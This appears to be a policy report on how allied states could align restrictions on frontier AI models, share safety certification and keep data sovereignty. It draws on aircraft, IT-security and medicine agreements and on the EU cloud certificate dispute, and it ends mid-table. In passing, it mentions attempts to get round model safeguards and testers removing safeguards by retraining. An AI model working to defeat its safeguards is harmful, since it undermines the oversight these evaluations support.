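# Harmonising AI model restrictions among allied states: shared safety certification and data sovereignty

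## Restrictions, standards, certificates and control of data

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few American companies make the strongest ones, which people use in much of the world. Allied governments restrict these models in different ways. Some control exports, some ban particular apps, some set duties for developers, and some ask for pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders evaluate a model before its developer releases it. A company that serves several allied countries therefore faces several sets of rules, and a country that relies on an ally's model is subject to rules that another government wrote.

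Harmonisation means bringing such rules closer together. Allied governments mostly want two things from it: shared safety certification, so that one good test of a model counts in many countries, and continued control of their own data and their access to the model. The second aim became pressing in June 2026, when a US order cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported.

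### What a state can restrict

A restriction is a legal or administrative limit on who may export, offer, buy or use a model.

A state may restrict the export of model weights, the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer, so the state may require a licence before a copy crosses the border. This only works in advance, because a domestic order will probably not recover a copy that is already on a foreign server.

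Most customers never obtain the weights, though. They send requests over the internet to the developer's computers and receive answers. A state can limit this remote access by ordering the developer to refuse certain customers, countries or nationalities, even for a model already in use. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

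A state can also limit a model's sale or use at home by keeping it off government computers, removing its app from app stores or requiring tests before sale. Such limits can also apply to domestic companies. *AI Diplomacy for a Multipolar World* (Heijmans, Högklint and Gomes, 2026) cites President Trump's February 2026 order that all US federal agencies stop using Anthropic, an American company.

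Finally, a state can forbid or set conditions on the transfer of users' data, including prompts, uploaded files and account details, to wherever the developer runs the model. Such a rule affects services hosted abroad but has little effect on downloaded models, because a hospital, for example, can run the weights on its own machines without sending data to anyone. Two allies can therefore have sensible reasons for restricting the same model differently.

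### Standards and certificates

*Technical Barriers to Trade* (2022), a handbook from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), explains that under World Trade Organization rules standards are voluntary and technical regulations are mandatory. In everyday use, people often call anything a government requires a "standard". The European Union likewise defines a standard as a technical specification from a recognised standards body "with which compliance is not compulsory". A standard gains force when a law, a contract or a buyer refers to it.

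In EU law, a "harmonised standard" is a European standard that a standards organisation adopts at the European Commission's request to help apply EU legislation. Between allied states, the term is useful in a wider sense, for an agreed technical requirement or test method that each state applies through its own law.

Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product or process meets a stated standard. ISO/IEC's international vocabulary, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines testing as determining a characteristic of something according to a procedure. The resulting measurement does not, by itself, establish whether the product meets the standard. *Certification*, a page by the European data-infrastructure association Gaia-X, reproduces the ISO definition of certification as "third-party attestation". The third party must be independent of the supplier and have no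 user's interest in the product. ISO/IEC count regulators and government purchasing offices among *second* parties, so a verdict from a government that also buys the model is arguably not a certificate in the strict sense.

### One model, three states

Suppose a company in Northland has built a model called Heron and wants to sell remote access to it at home and in two allied states, Eastland and Westland. Northland worries most that AI will help with cyberattacks, while Eastland worries most that it will help with biological weapons. Westland, whose language most models handle poorly, wants proof that Heron's safeguards also work in that language. The company's obligations depend on how the three governments have aligned their rules.

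Under loose coordination, governments exchange information and agree on broad principles, but each makes its own decisions. For example, the three states might declare that developers should test powerful models. The company would still have to study three laws, prepare for three rounds of tests and give three outside teams access to an unreleased model. Heron might go on sale in Northland in March and in Eastland in June, but may never be sold in Westland.

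Identical restrictions put the same ban, licence rule or threshold into every participating state's law. Suppose all three parliaments require a licence for any model that scores above a fixed mark on a named cyberattack test. The company has to read only one text, and if all three states apply the rule alike, a buyer whom Northland refuses cannot simply go to a reseller in Eastland. But the company still has to file three applications, because three ministries administer the rule and may judge the same facts differently. The shared rule also leaves out biology and Westland's language unless all three states adopt those concerns. When the test becomes outdated, the three parliaments have to amend the law together.

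Some rules also exclude different people when another state copies them. A Northland ban on access by "foreign nationals" excludes Eastlanders and Westlanders, while the same wording in Eastland's law excludes Northlanders. If all three allies adopted identical bans, each would exclude the other two's citizens.

Under a harmonised standard, the states agree to measure models the same way, with the same tasks, number of attempts, tools for the model and records kept by testers. The company builds one test set-up and produces evidence that all three states can compare. Each state decides what follows from the results. Above a certain score, Northland might require a special licence while Eastland forbids sale, and Westland can add its language test. The standard does not by itself oblige Eastland to accept a measurement made in Northland.

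Under a mutual recognition agreement, one state accepts another's tests or certificates without repeating them. A Northland laboratory that the other two governments trust can check Heron against all three sets of requirements, so one team handles the model instead of three. *Mutual recognition agreements*, a summary on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, describes this arrangement for industrial goods, where the importing country accepts results from bodies that the exporting country has designated. Without such an agreement, exporters need a new certificate in the destination country even for goods already certified at home, as the European Commission's *EU launches tool to help exporters seize benefits of Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2023) explains.

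Most mutual recognition leaves national rules in place. In *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016) distinguish between recognising another state's rules and recognising its tests. If Eastland recognised Northland's rules, Northland's approval alone would allow Heron to be sold in Eastland. They found only two examples of this for goods, the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand, and both rest on unusually deep economic integration. They counted more than 130 agreements that recognise only tests, under which the importing state keeps all its safety aims.

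The modest kind of agreement takes long negotiation and lasting trust in the other side's laboratories. Only two of the six sector agreements between the United States and the EU were operating when Correia de Brito and colleagues wrote. The savings can also be small, because most of the cost of selling across borders comes from differences between the rules, which an agreement on tests does not change. This is a reason to combine the methods. If the three states first agree on a standard and then recognise one another's results, Heron needs one main test, plus whatever Westland adds.

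### Who the allies are

Real allies work through groupings with very unequal powers.

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU takes part in its meetings. It has no founding treaty or formal powers, so its leaders' agreements take effect only if each member implements them domestically. Li (2026), in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power*, reported that AI companies came to the June 2026 summit in France asking for global rules while US strategic interests increasingly shape those rules.

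The EU can pass law that binds all 27 of its member states. The Five Eyes (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) share intelligence and so have practice in trusting one another with secrets, but they have no common legislature or joint market for AI.

The fourth grouping is a network of government testing bodies. Britain takes part through its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The UK government's December 2025 press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now called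 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it.

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance document, which covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep logs. A harmonised standard could build on this guidance, but a certificate would also need an agreed pass mark, which is not among the topics AISI lists.

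### Three questions inside "data sovereignty"

Data sovereignty is a state's ability to decide which law governs its data and who can reach it. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) follows a Stanford institute in using the term only for jurisdiction and "cloud sovereignty" for hosting location and access. In political argument, "data sovereignty" tends to cover all of these and more, but Eastland can have some of these kinds of control without the others when a hospital there sends patients' notes to Heron.

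Data residency means storing or processing data inside a given territory, whoever owns the servers. If Heron's developer rents a data centre in Eastland, for example, the notes need never leave the country. Residency is the easiest of the three to arrange, but it protects data less than it seems to. *Sovereign AI* (2025) points out that a requirement to store data locally does not stop foreign entities from accessing and managing it.

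Northland's courts may be able to demand the notes, because the developer is a Northland company and Northland's law may oblige it to hand over data it controls in any country, as the US CLOUD Act obliges American providers. heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that when French questioners raised this issue in 2025, Anton Carniaux of Microsoft France could not guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass their data to the US government without French consent. Carniaux added that this had never happened and that Microsoft checks each request, but must comply with valid ones.

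The hospital can lose Heron even if the notes stay in Eastland and no foreign court obtains them, because the developer could stop providing the service or Northland could order it to stop. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) makes a related distinction between legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction and ownership, and operational sovereignty, which concerns what an operator can do.

Each question needs a different remedy. Using servers in Eastland settles where the data is held. To protect the data from foreign courts, the hospital needs a provider outside their reach or encryption keys that only the hospital holds. Such keys protect stored files better than live prompts, because a model ordinarily needs the prompt unencrypted to answer it. The surest protection against a switch-off is a copy of the model's weights on machines that Eastland's own people can run.

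When the European Commission buys cloud services, it uses its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* to score them under separate headings for exposure to foreign law, control of data (including its location) and the ability to operate without foreign vendors. A service's overall level is the lowest it reaches under any heading, so storing data in a good location cannot make up for high exposure to foreign law. The Commission used the framework for a EUR 180 million contract awarded in April 2026, according to its *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026).

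The minimum level in that tender is called "data sovereignty" and is fairly modest. If a provider at that level loses access to the underlying foreign technology, the service keeps running but gets no more updates or security patches. The European Commission concedes that the top level, which allows no critical dependence on outsiders, is not realistic today because of chips and other hardware.

The hospital could not answer any of its questions from a safety certificate for Heron. The certificate would record that the model met stated requirements, such as refusing to help plan an attack. The same weights with the same safeguards should do equally well on that test in a Northland or an Eastland data centre, regardless of who owns the building or what a court orders next year. A certificate also does not guarantee supply. Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces an ISO note that a statement of conformity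 does not, of itself, give contractual or legal guarantees. Governments could add location or ownership to a certificate's requirements, but it would then certify something besides safety. The European Commission places security certificates under a separate heading from foreign law and data location.

### Where the two aims collide

Many governments want both sovereignty and cooperation with allies. In its international AI strategy, the Dutch government treats Europe's dependence on a few non-European providers as an economic and security risk, and also wants new partnerships with like-minded countries. These aims first conflict in testing, because testers need material that a state or company may refuse to send abroad.

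Export controls on model weights are the clearest example of how restrictions can hinder shared certification. Eastland's testers can learn a lot by questioning Heron over the internet, but they need the weights or the developer's help for closer work, such as retraining the model to see what it can do without its safeguards. If Northland requires a licence to export weights, sending a copy to Eastland's institute would require one too. The testers could work in Northland instead, but only for as long as Northland allowed it.

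Even ordinary early access can depend on the developer's government. Reuters, citing the Telegraph, reported that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share unreleased models with AISI, and then reversed itself (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The permission may not be secure. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asks whether the administration's unpublished framework for AI models rules out sharing them with foreign governments.

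Canada's institute, in a piece that AISI summarise, argues that evaluators should share results as openly as possible but withhold sensitive details, including test data on chemical, biological or cyber threats and methods of breaking a model's safeguards. There are good reasons for this, since attackers could use such material, and test questions that leak into training data stop measuring much. But Eastland might then receive Northland's verdict on Heron without the evidence behind it, and would have to trust the laboratory, especially on the dangers that most concern Eastland.

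Customers may be the ones who object to keeping logs. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company keeps Fable 5 customer data for 30 days to study and counter attempts to get round the safeguards, and that this policy has real drawbacks with customers. If Heron's developer did the same, a company subject to Northland's courts would hold the hospital's notes for a month. Deleting them immediately would protect patients better but would destroy the records in which the developer looks for attacks.

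## How allies share safety certificates for aircraft, security products and medicines

Allied governments already rely on one another's safety findings for products whose failure could kill people or expose secrets. The United States and the EU do this for aircraft and medicine factories, and a larger group of countries does it for the security of IT products. These arrangements show what a government wants to see before it trusts a foreign test, though none was designed for AI. The aircraft agreement has also had a serious failure.

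### Certifying and validating an aircraft

The United States and the EU signed their aviation safety agreement in 2008, and it took effect in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) carry it out. The *Agreement Between the United States of America and the European Community* requires each side to accept the other's findings and approvals on terms set out in annexes. Neither side has to accept the other's standards unless an annex provides for it. A Boeing aircraft sold in Europe must therefore still meet European requirements, but American officials can do most of the checking. In the Heron example, the equivalent is Northland's laboratory testing the model against Eastland's rules.

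The two sides write an annex for a subject only once they agree that their rules and practices are "sufficiently compatible". Each agency may then take part in the other's internal quality checks. Each must also help the other get "unimpeded access" to the companies it regulates and pass on information about accidents when asked.

Under EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, the manufacturer's home authority certifies a design, and the importer's authority then decides how much to check based on how new the design is. It accepts minor changes and most repair designs without an application. For larger but routine changes, it issues its own certificate within 15 working days, relying on the home authority's statement that the design meets the importer's requirements. A new type of airliner, or a change that involves new technology, goes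 through "technical validation", in which the importer's authority plans what to review and can examine the engineering directly.

The home authority decides how to classify a design. If the importer's authority disagrees, it must still follow that classification but can raise the disagreement in a later audit. The audits are not meant to reopen old certificates unless they find an unsafe condition or a breach of the environmental rules. The two agencies also record how many hours the importer's authority spends on each larger validation, because they want to reduce that time.

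There is a good case for aviation authorities relying on each other's checks, because EASA's engineers gain little by repeating a calculation that FAA engineers have already checked, and the manufacturer has to wait while they do it. But the less the importing country's authority checks, the more that country's passengers depend on how well the home authority did its job.

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines, in a new position, made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. A wrong reading from a single sensor could activate MCAS, and most pilots did not know the software existed. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

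On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor had repeatedly triggered MCAS, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

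China was the first to act, ordering its airlines on 11 March to ground all 96 of their MAX aircraft, and Indonesia announced a halt from the next day (Fortune, 2019). The FAA notified other countries on 11 March that the aircraft could keep flying. FlightGlobal suggests that people could still attribute China's decision to politics, but this became harder on 12 March, when Australia, Singapore, Britain, France and Germany also grounded the MAX. EASA then grounded it across the EU. Another Fortune report (2019) described Britain and Australia as breaking with a convention of following the FAA, which had defined airworthiness for decades.

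That evening the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, said its review gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" and that no other authority had sent data that would justify such an order. Canada grounded the MAX early on 13 March, and the FAA followed at three o'clock that afternoon.

The FAA had a reason for its position. It prided itself on acting only on data, and it did not yet have any from the Ethiopian aircraft's flight recorder. On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed FAA officials the flight paths of the two aircraft laid over each other. It also told them that a part from the wreckage showed the wing flaps had been up, the position in which MCAS can activate. The FAA's head of safety, Ali Bahrami, went straight to Elwell and recommended grounding the fleet.

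The foreign authorities were right to act before the manufacturer had shown the FAA its best evidence, because two new aircraft of the same model had crashed in similar ways within five months. If the suspicion had been wrong, airlines would have lost some money, whereas a third crash might have killed another planeload of people.

Article 15 of the treaty allows this sort of decision. Either side may take immediate measures to protect safety, and then has up to 15 days to inform the other. The ordinary way to stop accepting an ally's findings, under Article 18, would have been far too slow because it requires consultations and then 30 days' notice. Certificates issued before an Article 18 suspension also stay valid.

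The FAA later set up an international panel, with members from NASA and foreign aviation authorities, to review how it had approved the design. The panel's report was the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The panel found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved in overseeing it, to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). It also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design (Insurance Journal, 2019).

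Boeing's own staff had done much of the checking. The FAA lets selected Boeing employees approve parts of a design on its behalf, and the panel found signs of "undue pressures" on them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, which a whistleblower gave to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 39 percent of respondents in this role reported such pressure. In 2013 one of these employees had agreed to a plan not to emphasise MCAS as a new function, because Boeing feared that emphasising it would mean more certification work and pilot training. Four of them knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, a delay the pilot judged catastrophic. The committee's staff found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA.

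Some of this was within the rules. After the first crash, an FAA office reviewed its own work on MCAS, and its draft report of February 2019 found no violation by Boeing. This is a problem for anyone who relies on certificates, because an importer who asked whether the MAX met American requirements would have been told that it did.

European passengers had relied on Boeing's employees too, because Article 4 of the treaty gives findings by a company's authorised staff the same weight in Europe as the FAA's own. The agencies' division of work has a related weakness. The importer's authority concentrates on what is new, but it depends on the manufacturer and the home authority to identify what is new. Boeing had good commercial reasons to present MCAS as a small addition to an old system.

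EASA checked for itself that the repaired aircraft was safe rather than relying only on the FAA's judgement. Within days of the grounding, it set four conditions, listed in Wings Magazine: investigators had to sufficiently understand both accidents, EASA itself had to approve Boeing's design changes and make them mandatory, crews had to be properly trained, and EASA had to complete its own extended design review. The review took around 20 experts around 20 months, according to EASA (2020).

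EASA let the MAX fly again on 27 January 2021 through a new safety directive, *Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 (MAX) Aeroplanes* (2021), and published its findings the same day in its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021). EASA's head, Patrick Ky, stressed that the agency had run its own flight and simulator tests. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) also reports that Ky told the European Parliament the agreement had gradually reduced EASA's part in projects the FAA had approved. He promised that EASA would judge American aircraft more independently.

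Even so, neither side gave up on recognition. The agencies had widened automatic acceptance in March 2018, according to EASA's advice to American applicants. The FAA had certified the MAX a year earlier, so this change cannot have caused the original mistake. The agencies revised the procedures again in November 2023 and June 2025, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement*. The 2023 revision is still meant to make the most of the exporting authority's work and reduce the importer's. Europe seems to have responded to the MAX by checking some things more carefully, but not by certifying every American aircraft from scratch.

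### Security certificates for IT products

Governments use the Common Criteria, an international standard, to check whether products such as firewalls and smart cards are secure. A laboratory examines the product, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

The standard has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, according to the EU regulation reproduced by Lexaris. A higher level means that the evaluators examined the product more closely, not necessarily that it is more secure. At level 2, they work mainly from design descriptions and their own tests. At level 4, they also see at least some of the source code.

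Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept one another's security certificates. The 2000 version covered certificates up to level 4. Members narrowed this in 2014, and recognition now generally stops at level 2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page by BSI, Germany's cybersecurity authority. The main exception is for products evaluated against a "collaborative protection profile", an agreed set of security requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls. These profiles can include checks up to level 4.

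The members wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce. Two good laboratories could each evaluate a firewall at level 4 but spend their time on different parts of it, and a buyer abroad would struggle to tell what the two certificates had in common. With a shared profile, both laboratories check the same things. The members therefore kept deeper recognition only where they had first agreed in detail on what to test.

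Some European countries recognise each other's certificates at higher evaluation levels, and the EU has built its own certification scheme on their agreement. CSEC, the Swedish certification body, publishes procedures for running the EU scheme alongside the wider arrangement. A government can therefore accept deep evaluations from a few close partners and shallow ones from a larger group.

A country can join the wider arrangement just to accept certificates. If it also wants to issue them, other members first examine its certification body and then recheck it periodically.

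A government may also refuse to recognise a certificate on national security grounds if it wants to use the product to protect classified information. In an earlier text of the arrangement published by Common Criteria, the refusal holds "in respect of that application only", so a tax office could buy a firewall on the basis of an ally's certificate while the same country's intelligence service insisted on testing it again. Even without this exception, the obligation is fairly weak, since members "should" recognise certificates, whereas the aviation treaty uses "shall".

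### Inspecting medicine factories

The United States and the EU first agreed to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories in 1998. Each side was supposed to assess the other's inspectors during a transition period, but they never finished, and the agreement went unused. In 2016, Correia de Brito and colleagues counted four sector agreements that were still not operating, including this one.

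The second attempt began in 2014. Every EU member state has its own inspectorate (some have several), so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not assess Europe as a whole. Its staff observed European auditors examining the national inspectorates, then judged each country separately. When the revised agreement took effect in November 2017, the FDA had approved eight of the 28 member states. It approved the last one, Slovakia, in July 2019, about five years after the second attempt began and 21 years after the original agreement.

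Recognition now covers inspections for most human medicines. The two sides left vaccines, medicines made from blood plasma and veterinary medicines for later. Either side can still inspect a factory itself if it sees a reason to.

The agreement covers inspections of whether a factory makes a medicine cleanly and consistently. Each side still decides separately whether the medicine works and whether its side effects are acceptable. Agreeing on factories was probably easier because officials in Washington and Brussels can want the same hygiene rules even when they disagree about a particular drug.

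### Whether AI models meet the conditions

All three arrangements depend on a reasonably stable standard, assessors the other side has checked, access to the evidence, and a right to refuse. AI models meet some of these conditions better than others.

The standard is the hardest, because governments have no settled limit on how much help a model may give with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. When an aircraft has an unusual feature that the existing rules do not cover, aviation authorities write a "special condition" for it. A new special condition normally sends the design to technical validation, the most laborious route. Nearly every requirement for Heron would be a special condition, so Eastland would end up doing most of the work that recognition is meant to save.

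Eastland could still accept part of Northland's work. It could take Northland's measurements and apply its own pass mark, or it could follow the medicines agreement and accept Northland's inspection of the company. That inspection would check whether the company guards its model weights, keeps proper logs and tests models before release. A company's procedures usually change more slowly than its models, so an inspection would stay useful for longer than a test score. It would not be enough alone, because a well-run company can still build a dangerous model, just as a clean factory can make a harmful drug. Some proposals go beyond inspecting companies and would certify whole jurisdictions.

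Changes after release are another problem. An aircraft certificate covers a fixed design, and engineers can usually work out in advance whether a new bracket will affect its weight or strength. A Common Criteria certificate covers a particular version of a product. But Heron's developer might retrain the model, adjust its safeguards or connect it to a web browser any week. Even a little retraining can badly weaken a model's safeguards, and testers can't infer much about a change's effects from its size. If Eastland copied the aviation rule and accepted minor changes automatically, it might accept some that make Heron much less safe.

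AI testers can rerun an automated test in hours, while a flight-test programme takes months. Northland and Eastland could therefore agree that Heron's certificate lapses after every change until the model passes the automated tests again. Experts who try to break the safeguards by hand are scarcer, so they would probably return only for major changes. But if the developer decides which changes are major, it has the same incentive to call a change minor that Boeing had with MCAS.

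Eastland would also need to know which version of Heron its hospitals are using. An inspector can read an aircraft's serial number, but someone who sends Heron a question over the internet cannot see which model answered. The developer could keep signed records of every version, and Eastland's testers could send test questions to the live service without warning. Both are feasible, but an agreement would have to provide for them.

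The network of government institutes that would assess AI models is still young. Its members share advice on methods and have begun to run joint tests, but they do not yet inspect and approve one another. The medicines agreement suggests that this could take years, even though drug inspectorates had long experience and detailed written rules. The process might go faster for AI, because there are far fewer institutes to assess, and two of them can test the same model and compare their results directly. Eastland could also start with one or two institutes instead of waiting for every ally, as the FDA started with eight countries.

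The MAX case shows the risk of relying on company staff for official safety findings. AI developers do a lot of safety testing themselves, and Northland might well let Heron's developer run some of the official tests. If it does, any certificate should show which findings came from government testers and which came from the company. The aviation treaty gives both kinds of finding the same validity, a rule Eastland would be unwise to copy.

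Existing agreements partly solve the problem of access to evidence. Under the aviation treaty, officials may not show a company's confidential data to anyone outside their own government without the owner's consent, unless the law requires it. A similar rule could protect Heron's trade secrets. It would do less to protect state secrets, such as Northland's test questions about biological weapons, and it would not remove the need for a licence to send the weights abroad. The Common Criteria members responded to limited trust by narrowing what they recognise from one another. Eastland might likewise accept tests based on questioning Heron when an office wants to use it for translation, but ask for closer access before its army or power companies rely on the model.

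The right to refuse is the easiest condition to meet on paper. Eastland could order the developer to stop serving customers there, and should be able to do so on suspicion, as EASA did, without first proving its case to Northland. Such an order would do little about weights people had already downloaded. Deciding when to allow a model back into use is harder. EASA could lift its ban with some confidence because it could assign about 20 experts to the job. If Eastland has no testers of its own, it can suspend Heron in a day but will have to rely on Northland's judgement about when to restore it.

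## The EU cloud certificate and the dispute over sovereignty requirements

The agreements on aircraft, IT products and medicines help a government judge whether a product is safe. Since 2019 the EU has been trying to create a similar certificate for the security of cloud services, through which many customers reach frontier models. The planned certificate, called EUCS, stalled after some governments asked for it to also show that no foreign government could access a customer's data.

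### Five years of drafts

The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 provides for certificates that are valid in every member state. That year the European Commission asked ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to prepare one for cloud services, according to Euronews. A Spanish hospital could have relied on a cloud certificate issued in Germany. Hogan Lovells' *EUCS* dates the first draft to December 2020. The draft had three levels (basic, substantial and high) and dealt mainly with technical matters such as encryption and control of staff access.

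The certificate would be voluntary, but some providers might have little choice about applying for it. Skadden's *Latest Draft of the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme* (2023) explains that another EU law, the NIS 2 Directive, lets member states require important organisations to use only certified products and services. Providers that could not meet one of the certificate's conditions could therefore be shut out of sales to hospitals and power companies.

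France also wanted the certificate to address foreign law. Its cybersecurity agency runs a national label, SecNumCloud, and in 2022 added rules meant to protect data from non-European law. A provider must have its headquarters in the EU, and non-EU shareholders may hold no more than 24 percent each and 39 percent together. France argues that good technical security does little for a customer if a foreign court can order the provider to hand over the data.

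France also had its own label, SecNumCloud, to protect. Under the Cybersecurity Act, a national scheme stops having effect once an EU scheme covers the same services. An EU certificate without rules on foreign law might therefore have replaced SecNumCloud with something weaker.

Later drafts added sovereignty requirements to the highest level, "high". Inside Privacy's *Implications of the EU Cybersecurity Scheme for Cloud Services* warned that this could stop non-EU providers from selling some "high" level services to European customers. After objections, the drafters confined the strictest rules to a new level, "high+". IAPP's *New draft EU Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services under review* reports that only EU-based companies could operate a service at that level, with no non-EU entity in effective control. R Street's *European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud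 Services (EUCS)* (2024) mentions a possible exception for "trusted foreign cloud providers".

To qualify under one 2023 draft, American companies would have had to form a joint venture with a European company and keep customers' data in the EU, according to iTnews Asia's *EU drops sovereignty requirements in cybersecurity certification scheme*. This is feasible, at least for a large company. In France, S3NS, which is controlled by Thales and runs Google's cloud technology, received the SecNumCloud label in December 2025.

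Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden were among the governments that objected to the headquarters rules. European banks, clearing houses and insurers thought the certificate should cover only technical requirements, iTnews Asia reports. BSA's *European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services* (2024), a lobbying document from an American software industry group, warned of less choice in Europe. The US Trade Representative listed the drafts in its annual report on trade barriers.

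Many European technology companies sided with France. They had a commercial interest in the rules, which would have kept their largest competitors out of part of the market, but their security argument was also reasonable. DIGITAL SME's *Changes to the EU Cloud Services Cybersecurity Certification Scheme*, a statement by an association of smaller European technology firms, said the rules would protect sensitive data from unlawful access.

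ENISA's draft of 22 March 2024 dropped the sovereignty requirements. Providers would only have to state where they store and process data and which laws apply to it. Euronews reported that the draft described the certificate as "a technical tool designed to provide information to customers". At the "high" level, the provider's statement would also be verified, according to R Street. Reuters' *EU drops sovereignty requirements in cybersecurity certification scheme, document shows* (2024) noted that the change might make it easier for Amazon, Google and Microsoft to bid for European contracts. Airbus, Deutsche Telekom and Orange were among 18 companies that protested the change.

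Approval seemed possible within weeks, but the EU still has not adopted the certificate. Both sides could reasonably prefer no EU certificate to one on the other's terms, which helps explain the deadlock. Without an agreement, France still had SecNumCloud, a label it might have lost under a certificate without headquarters rules. The Dutch could still buy from any American provider, and including those rules might have reduced that choice.

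### What an American court can reach

The French concern is mostly about the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. US prosecutors had a warrant for the emails, but Microsoft argued that a US warrant did not apply to a server in Dublin, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress changed the law before the Supreme Court could rule. A provider under US jurisdiction must now produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored.

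American police still generally need a judge to agree that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime before they can read someone's emails or files on European servers. The provider can ask a court to cancel an order that conflicts with foreign law, but the Act's special procedure for this is only available if the foreign country has signed a data access agreement with the United States. Otherwise the provider depends on the court's general willingness to take foreign law into account.

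Because the Act applies based on who controls the data, using a provider headquartered in Europe protects data better than just storing it in a European data centre. The protection is incomplete, since American courts may also have jurisdiction over a European company that does enough business in the United States.

Britain signed a data access agreement with the United States in 2019, and it took effect in 2022. Before then, British police who wanted messages held by an American company usually had to go through the US government, which could take many months. They can now send an order for a serious criminal case directly to the company, and American investigators can do the same with British companies. American orders under the agreement may not target people in Britain.

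The United States can still use its ordinary powers to obtain British data outside the agreement. A British hospital that stores files with an American provider therefore gets better procedures, but it is not immune from US demands for those files. The agreement mainly benefits police in both countries. Australia has a similar agreement, and the EU has negotiated for one on and off since 2019.

The EU-US Data Privacy Framework governs whether European companies may send personal data to the United States. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, largely because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. Under the 2023 framework, American companies that promise to follow its privacy rules can receive European personal data. The US government also agreed to limit surveillance and set up a special court to hear complaints.

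Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the framework, arguing among other things that the special court is not independent. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in September 2025, and Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice. The framework was still part of EU law in June 2026, when the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) described it as consistent with the Commission's new plans. The document also says that the framework "does not remove sovereignty concerns about dependence on third-country providers". Even if Latombe loses, an American provider could still have to stop serving a European customer.

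### A privacy certificate that allies accept

Several allies already share a privacy certificate that avoids this dispute because it covers less. It comes from the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum, whose members include Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States, with Britain as an associate. An approved body checks whether a company meets common requirements, such as telling people how it uses their data, keeping the data secure and handling complaints. The Forum began issuing certificates in June 2025, building on an older scheme among Asia-Pacific economies.

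Each member keeps its own privacy law, and its regulator can still act against a certified company. But a certificate can save work. Japan and Singapore, for example, let companies rely on this kind of certification when they send personal data abroad. A company can also show the same evidence about its privacy practices to customers in several countries.

The certificate covers how a company behaves, but not where it is headquartered or what its government may demand of it. This is probably why the United States can take part, since no member has to declare another member's companies unsafe because of the laws they are subject to.

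The EU considers this kind of certificate too weak for its citizens' data. When the EU recognised Japan's privacy law as adequate in 2019, Japan agreed not to let companies use the older Asia-Pacific certificate to pass European data on to other countries. A certificate that leaves national law unchanged is easier to share, but not every ally will rely on it.

### The 2026 proposals

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission presented its Tech Sovereignty Package. It contains two draft laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) and a second Chips Act for semiconductors, as well as plans for open-source software. According to the Commission, three non-EU companies control over 70 percent of Europe's cloud market, and European providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022. Nine days after the package appeared, Anthropic suspended its most advanced models. Dutch minister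 Aerdts (2026) later told parliament that Europe had no comparable alternative.

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) would move data control out of the security certificate and into a separate system. The European Commission argues that certificates under the Cybersecurity Act can test technical security but are "not suited for addressing sovereignty concerns". It proposes four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services sold to public bodies. Its *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the conditions.

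| Level | Who checks the provider | Can a foreign owner control the provider? | Security certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
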